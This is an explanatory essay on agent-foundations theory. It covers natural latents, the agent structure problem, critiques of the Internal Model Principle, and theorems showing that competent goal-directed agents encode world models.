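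Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks appear to contain concepts that humans can interpret. Researchers can also merge parts of different networks successfully, which suggests the networks represent things in similar ways. Harwood's explanation fits this evidence about as well. Babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, many networks learn from human-made text and pictures, and networks often resemble one another in design and training data. Convergence between systems with very different senses and histories would be better evidence for the hypothesis.

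The translation theorem is a partial answer. If two agents agree on their predictions and on the division into X₁ and X₂, a natural latent of one is a function of any mediating latent the other uses, even if their brains or architectures are completely different. The observer therefore affects what is natural only by choosing the observations and how to split them.

That influence can still be large. In the three-bit example, the data contain two copies of B and the two private bits. If an observer puts both copies of B into X₁ and both private bits into X₂, the parts share no information. The natural latent is then a constant, and B fails redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on a split a crucial assumption, and the theorem does not show why different minds would agree.

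The gas is more favourable to the hypothesis. An observer can divide it into left and right halves, top and bottom halves or a hundred chunks, and each piece will give nearly the same temperature. A latent that stays natural under so many divisions depends much less on the observer. A die's bias is more sensitive to the choice of division. It is approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls, but far from redundant over individual rolls, because a single roll reveals very little about it.

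## Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

Faustino's definition of a model and the feedback test for abstractions both start from a full description of a system's internals. The agent structure problem is instead to work out what must be inside a system from what it achieves. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets out the mathematical objects an answer would need.

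### Altair's formal version

Altair splits the world into a policy and an environment. At each step the environment produces an observation, the policy uses it to update its memory and choose an action, and the environment uses the action to update its own state. "Policy" is a neutral word for anything that chooses actions, whether or not it is an agent. The set-up also needs:

- a class of environments with the same set of possible states, so that results in different environments are comparable;
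- a class of policies, described in enough detail that each has an inside as well as a behaviour;
- a performance measure, which gives each policy a number for how well it does across all the environments by time t;
- a structure score between 0 and 1, where an ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0.

The hoped-for theorem is that every policy π satisfies

structure(π) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε depends on how long the policy has run, how far its performance falls short of the ideal and how long its description is. Setting ε = 1 makes the statement true but empty. Altair wants ε to tend to zero as policies run longer, perform better and have shorter descriptions. Given a machine learning model's size, running time and performance, such a theorem would then say how much agent structure the model must have at a minimum.

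Altair does not call this a conjecture, because he has not defined the structure score or the performance measure. The limit might not exist, or it might depend on which quantity changes fastest. There might also be a family of policies that perform perfectly in the long run and score zero. His working idea of agent structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of the agent's values that is used to pick the best result. Faustino's definition leaves out the values.

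The environments have to be varied because a simple rule can do very well in a narrow class of them. If every environment is a maze without loops and the only aim is to reach the end, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will succeed every time, even though few people would consider it much of an agent.

### Removing the lookup tables

A lookup table can still produce agent-like behaviour across varied environments, but its size grows very quickly with the number of steps. With four possible observations at each step, a table for ten steps needs 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 entries for the full histories alone, and 1,398,100 if it also covers each shorter history. Each further step multiplies the number of entries by about four.

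Altair therefore proposes a limit on the length of a policy's description. A table that contains a pattern may have a shorter equivalent, and whatever produces the pattern becomes the structure of the shorter policy. But the limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, or no policy that performs well will remain.

The theorem has to include running time because a table can be simpler than a planner over short runs. Suppose there are four possible actions, so that each table entry takes two bits, and the shortest good planner takes one megabyte. A ten-step table needs about 0.35 megabytes, which is within the limit, but an eleven-step table needs about 1.4 megabytes, which exceeds it.

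Altair also considers testing policies in more environments, until a table has no entry for one of the histories that come up. A larger table could cover the new cases, so this works only if the range of environments keeps growing while the policy stays fixed.

### What the Internal Model Principle lacks

At the end of his second post, Faustino compares the Internal Model Principle with this set-up and concludes that the principle falls short because it has no measure of performance across different policies and its controller does not act on its environment. He illustrates the second problem with a self-driving car whose environment has the same states whether the car is at position 10 or 20, and whether or not it is moving.

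Faustino is right that the theorem can't rank controllers by performance, but his argument for this is not quite right. He argues that the theorem makes the controller's update rule unique, so there is only one policy and nothing to compare it with. The rule is unique for a given world, but a different controller would make it a different world. For example, the agent that waits for the target on a circle of four squares can be replaced with one that always moves one square to the right. Both worlds satisfy all the theorem's conditions, and in both the controller's rule is αC(j) = j + 1. The waiting agent ends up with the target from all 16 starting positions. The agent that always moves stays the same distance from the target, so it succeeds only from the four positions where they start together. The theorem gives both agents the same internal model, so it can't show which one performs better.

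He proposes two extensions:

1. Systems that approximately regulate their internal state should have approximate models of their environments.
2. The controller should regulate the external environment, rather than only its own state.

The first would allow for better and worse policies, and the second would make the controller more like an agent. Faustino thinks the two together would provide a selection theorem and might give insight into the agent structure problem.

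The first extension needs more than a tolerance for small errors. Suppose the target on the circle may move one square in either direction or stand still, and the agent always steps to the square where it last saw the target. Once it has caught up, the agent is never more than one square away, however unpredictable the target is. The agent records the target's last position but has no rule for predicting the next one. Approximate regulation alone therefore does not imply a model of the environment's dynamics. A theorem would have to exclude controllers that continually observe the target, or require a task that cannot be solved by observation alone.

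Faustino takes agent structure to consist of models and search. Even if both extensions succeeded, they would give a theorem about models and would not address search, so they would not settle the problem.

### Harwood's seven improvements

Harwood lists seven ways to improve the principle, and some overlap with Faustino's proposals and criticisms.

| Harwood's improvement | Counterpart in Faustino's posts |
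|---|---|
| Let the controller use observations even in good states | Partial: he wants approximate regulation but does not propose dropping feedback |
| Require a causal link between the world and the model | None |
| Make the conditions harder to satisfy | Partial: he finds non-trivial examples scarce |
| Require a model of bad states as well as good ones | None |
| Include optimization and degrees of goodness | Partial: he wants a measure of performance |
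| Include randomness | The same criticism |
| Include the controller's actions | His second extension |

The most important addition is the requirement of a causal link. Under the principle, two clocks in different towns are models of each other, even though moving the hands of one does not change the other. An agent's world model should change when the agent learns that the world has changed. This requirement cannot simply be added to the theorem, because the theorem's controller runs on its own in good states and so cannot respond to new information. Harwood's first two improvements therefore have to be made together.

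His request for harder conditions draws on an example from Thobani. A radioactive rock lies on a shore where high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave either throws the rock far up the beach, if it is high, or drags it down to the seabed, if it is low, and the rock stays there. The rock's location shows which kind of wave came first, and its radioactivity shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Together these determine whether the present wave is high or low, so the rock meets the theorem's conditions and counts as a model of the waves. Thobani argues that a real model must make predictions that represent things in the target system and that an agent can use, but nothing uses the rock's state to predict anything.

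Harwood also wants the controller to model bad states, since an agent has to understand its situation before it can improve it, but the principle describes only what happens once everything is already going well. He concludes that the principle's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour.

Faustino notes that the controllers in results like the Good Regulator Theorem respond to a random environment without modelling how it changes. The controller in the Internal Model Principle does model the changes, but it does not respond to the environment. He would like to see the two approaches combined.

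### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A theorem from Google DeepMind comes much closer to what Faustino and Harwood want, although it does not build on the Internal Model Principle. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent can see the current state and can reach every state from every other.

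The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions based on it. A goal may be a single condition, such as eventually reaching a certain state, or a sequence of conditions, and it may offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

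Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does not act randomly and that, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that an observer who knows only how the agent responds to goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If δ is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.024 for depth 1,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. At depth 101, a transition with a probability of 0.01 has an error bound of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not need to know that the transition can happen.

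The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a switch opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent will press it ten times. Its goal is either to start with action a and have the door open at most k times, or to start with action b and have it open more than k times. The first action commits the agent to one alternative. For k = 2, the better choice is "more than two", which succeeds 62% of the time. For k = 3, it is "at most three", which succeeds 65% of the time. An observer who sees an optimal agent change its choice at k = 3 can infer, without watching the door, that it opens roughly three times in ten.

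A less competent agent gives a less precise answer. If an agent only has to reach half the best possible success rate, it could switch at two, three or four. The error bound therefore depends on δ.

The theorem meets both of Faustino's requests in substance. The agent acts on its environment, and approximate competence implies an approximate model with an explicit error. The theorem also allows for randomness in the environment and covers every state, not only the good ones. Thobani's rock does not qualify because it cannot pursue goals. Altair suggests looking for weaker results, including one that policies which perform well contain a model of their particular environment. Richens and colleagues prove something close to this.

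Long-term goals are essential because, as Richens and colleagues also prove, even optimal behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities when an agent cares only about the state immediately after its next action. They construct such an agent whose choices remain optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Competence at every goal is a demanding assumption, so they also tested agents that do not meet it. They randomly generated one environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them. Yet a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. Good average performance was enough in this small environment,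 but the experiment does not prove that it always is.

The set-up still differs from Altair's in an important way, because it has one environment and many goals, whereas Altair has many environments and one measure of success. Altair's agent has to find out which environment it is in, while the agent in the theorem must already know the relevant probabilities when it first acts. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt is closer to Altair's version and to Harwood's causal request. Richens and colleagues describe it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

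### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random and may see only part of the environment's state.

For random agents, Cifuentes requires δ to be less than ½. An agent that tosses a coin at every either-or choice always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that threshold, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the two are far enough apart. With n attempts, which require goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

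√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For a probability of 0.5 and 100 attempts, this is about 0.08 when δ is 0.1 and 0.14 when δ is 0.45. Random choices make the recovered model less precise, but a competent agent still needs the information.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when all states look identical to it. This is because the theorem defines goals in terms of the environment's real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Goals also have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. Only the first action requires knowledge, because the agent must compare two probabilities to choose it.

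Cifuentes acknowledges both points. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Since real agents usually have limited time and can judge success only from what they observe, this part of the extension is much less informative about them than the part on random choices.

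In a further improvement, Cifuentes requires the agent to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, each a single sequence of outcomes. By contrast, in the door example, "at most three openings in ten attempts" covers 176 sequences of openings and failures, and the complete either-or goal covers all 1,024. If an optimal agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row, then the probability of an opening must lie between about 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that do not choose at random, the method's error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

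### A model in the behaviour or in the structure

The estimates in these theorems depend only on the agent's policy, meaning which actions it takes for each goal and history. The results therefore apply to any architecture and do not require access to the agent's internal workings. Richens and colleagues suggest using the recovered model to check the plans of AI systems that know more about their surroundings than their supervisors do.

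But the same generality limits what the theorems can contribute to the agent structure problem. An observer would recover the same world model from a planner and from a lookup table copied from it. The table's entries carry the model's information, but no part of the table works as a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In Altair's terms, their theorem applies to a class of policies that still includes lookup tables.

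Adding his limit on description length would help. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so a policy of limited size cannot store an answer for each goal and has to calculate many answers from something shorter. A world model combined with search is an obvious candidate.

For the goals in Cifuentes's proof for hidden states, a short program can do as well as any planner without searching through possible plans. It uses the transition probabilities and some arithmetic to compare two probabilities, takes the corresponding first action and then moves at random. A theorem about search would need goals that no such shortcut can handle, and perhaps a limit on the program's running time as well as its size.

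Winter Cross, another Dovetail fellow, starts instead with a policy's internal workings. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* represents policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states whose next state depends on the present one and the latest input. The paper aims to infer something concrete about a policy's structure from its robust behaviour alone. Such machines cannot store an unlimited table. One with 1,000 states that receives one of four possible observations at each of ten steps must end up in the same state after many of the 1,048,576 possible histories, and from then on it cannot tell those histories apart. To keep performing well, it must group histories in a way that preserves the information its later choices depend on.
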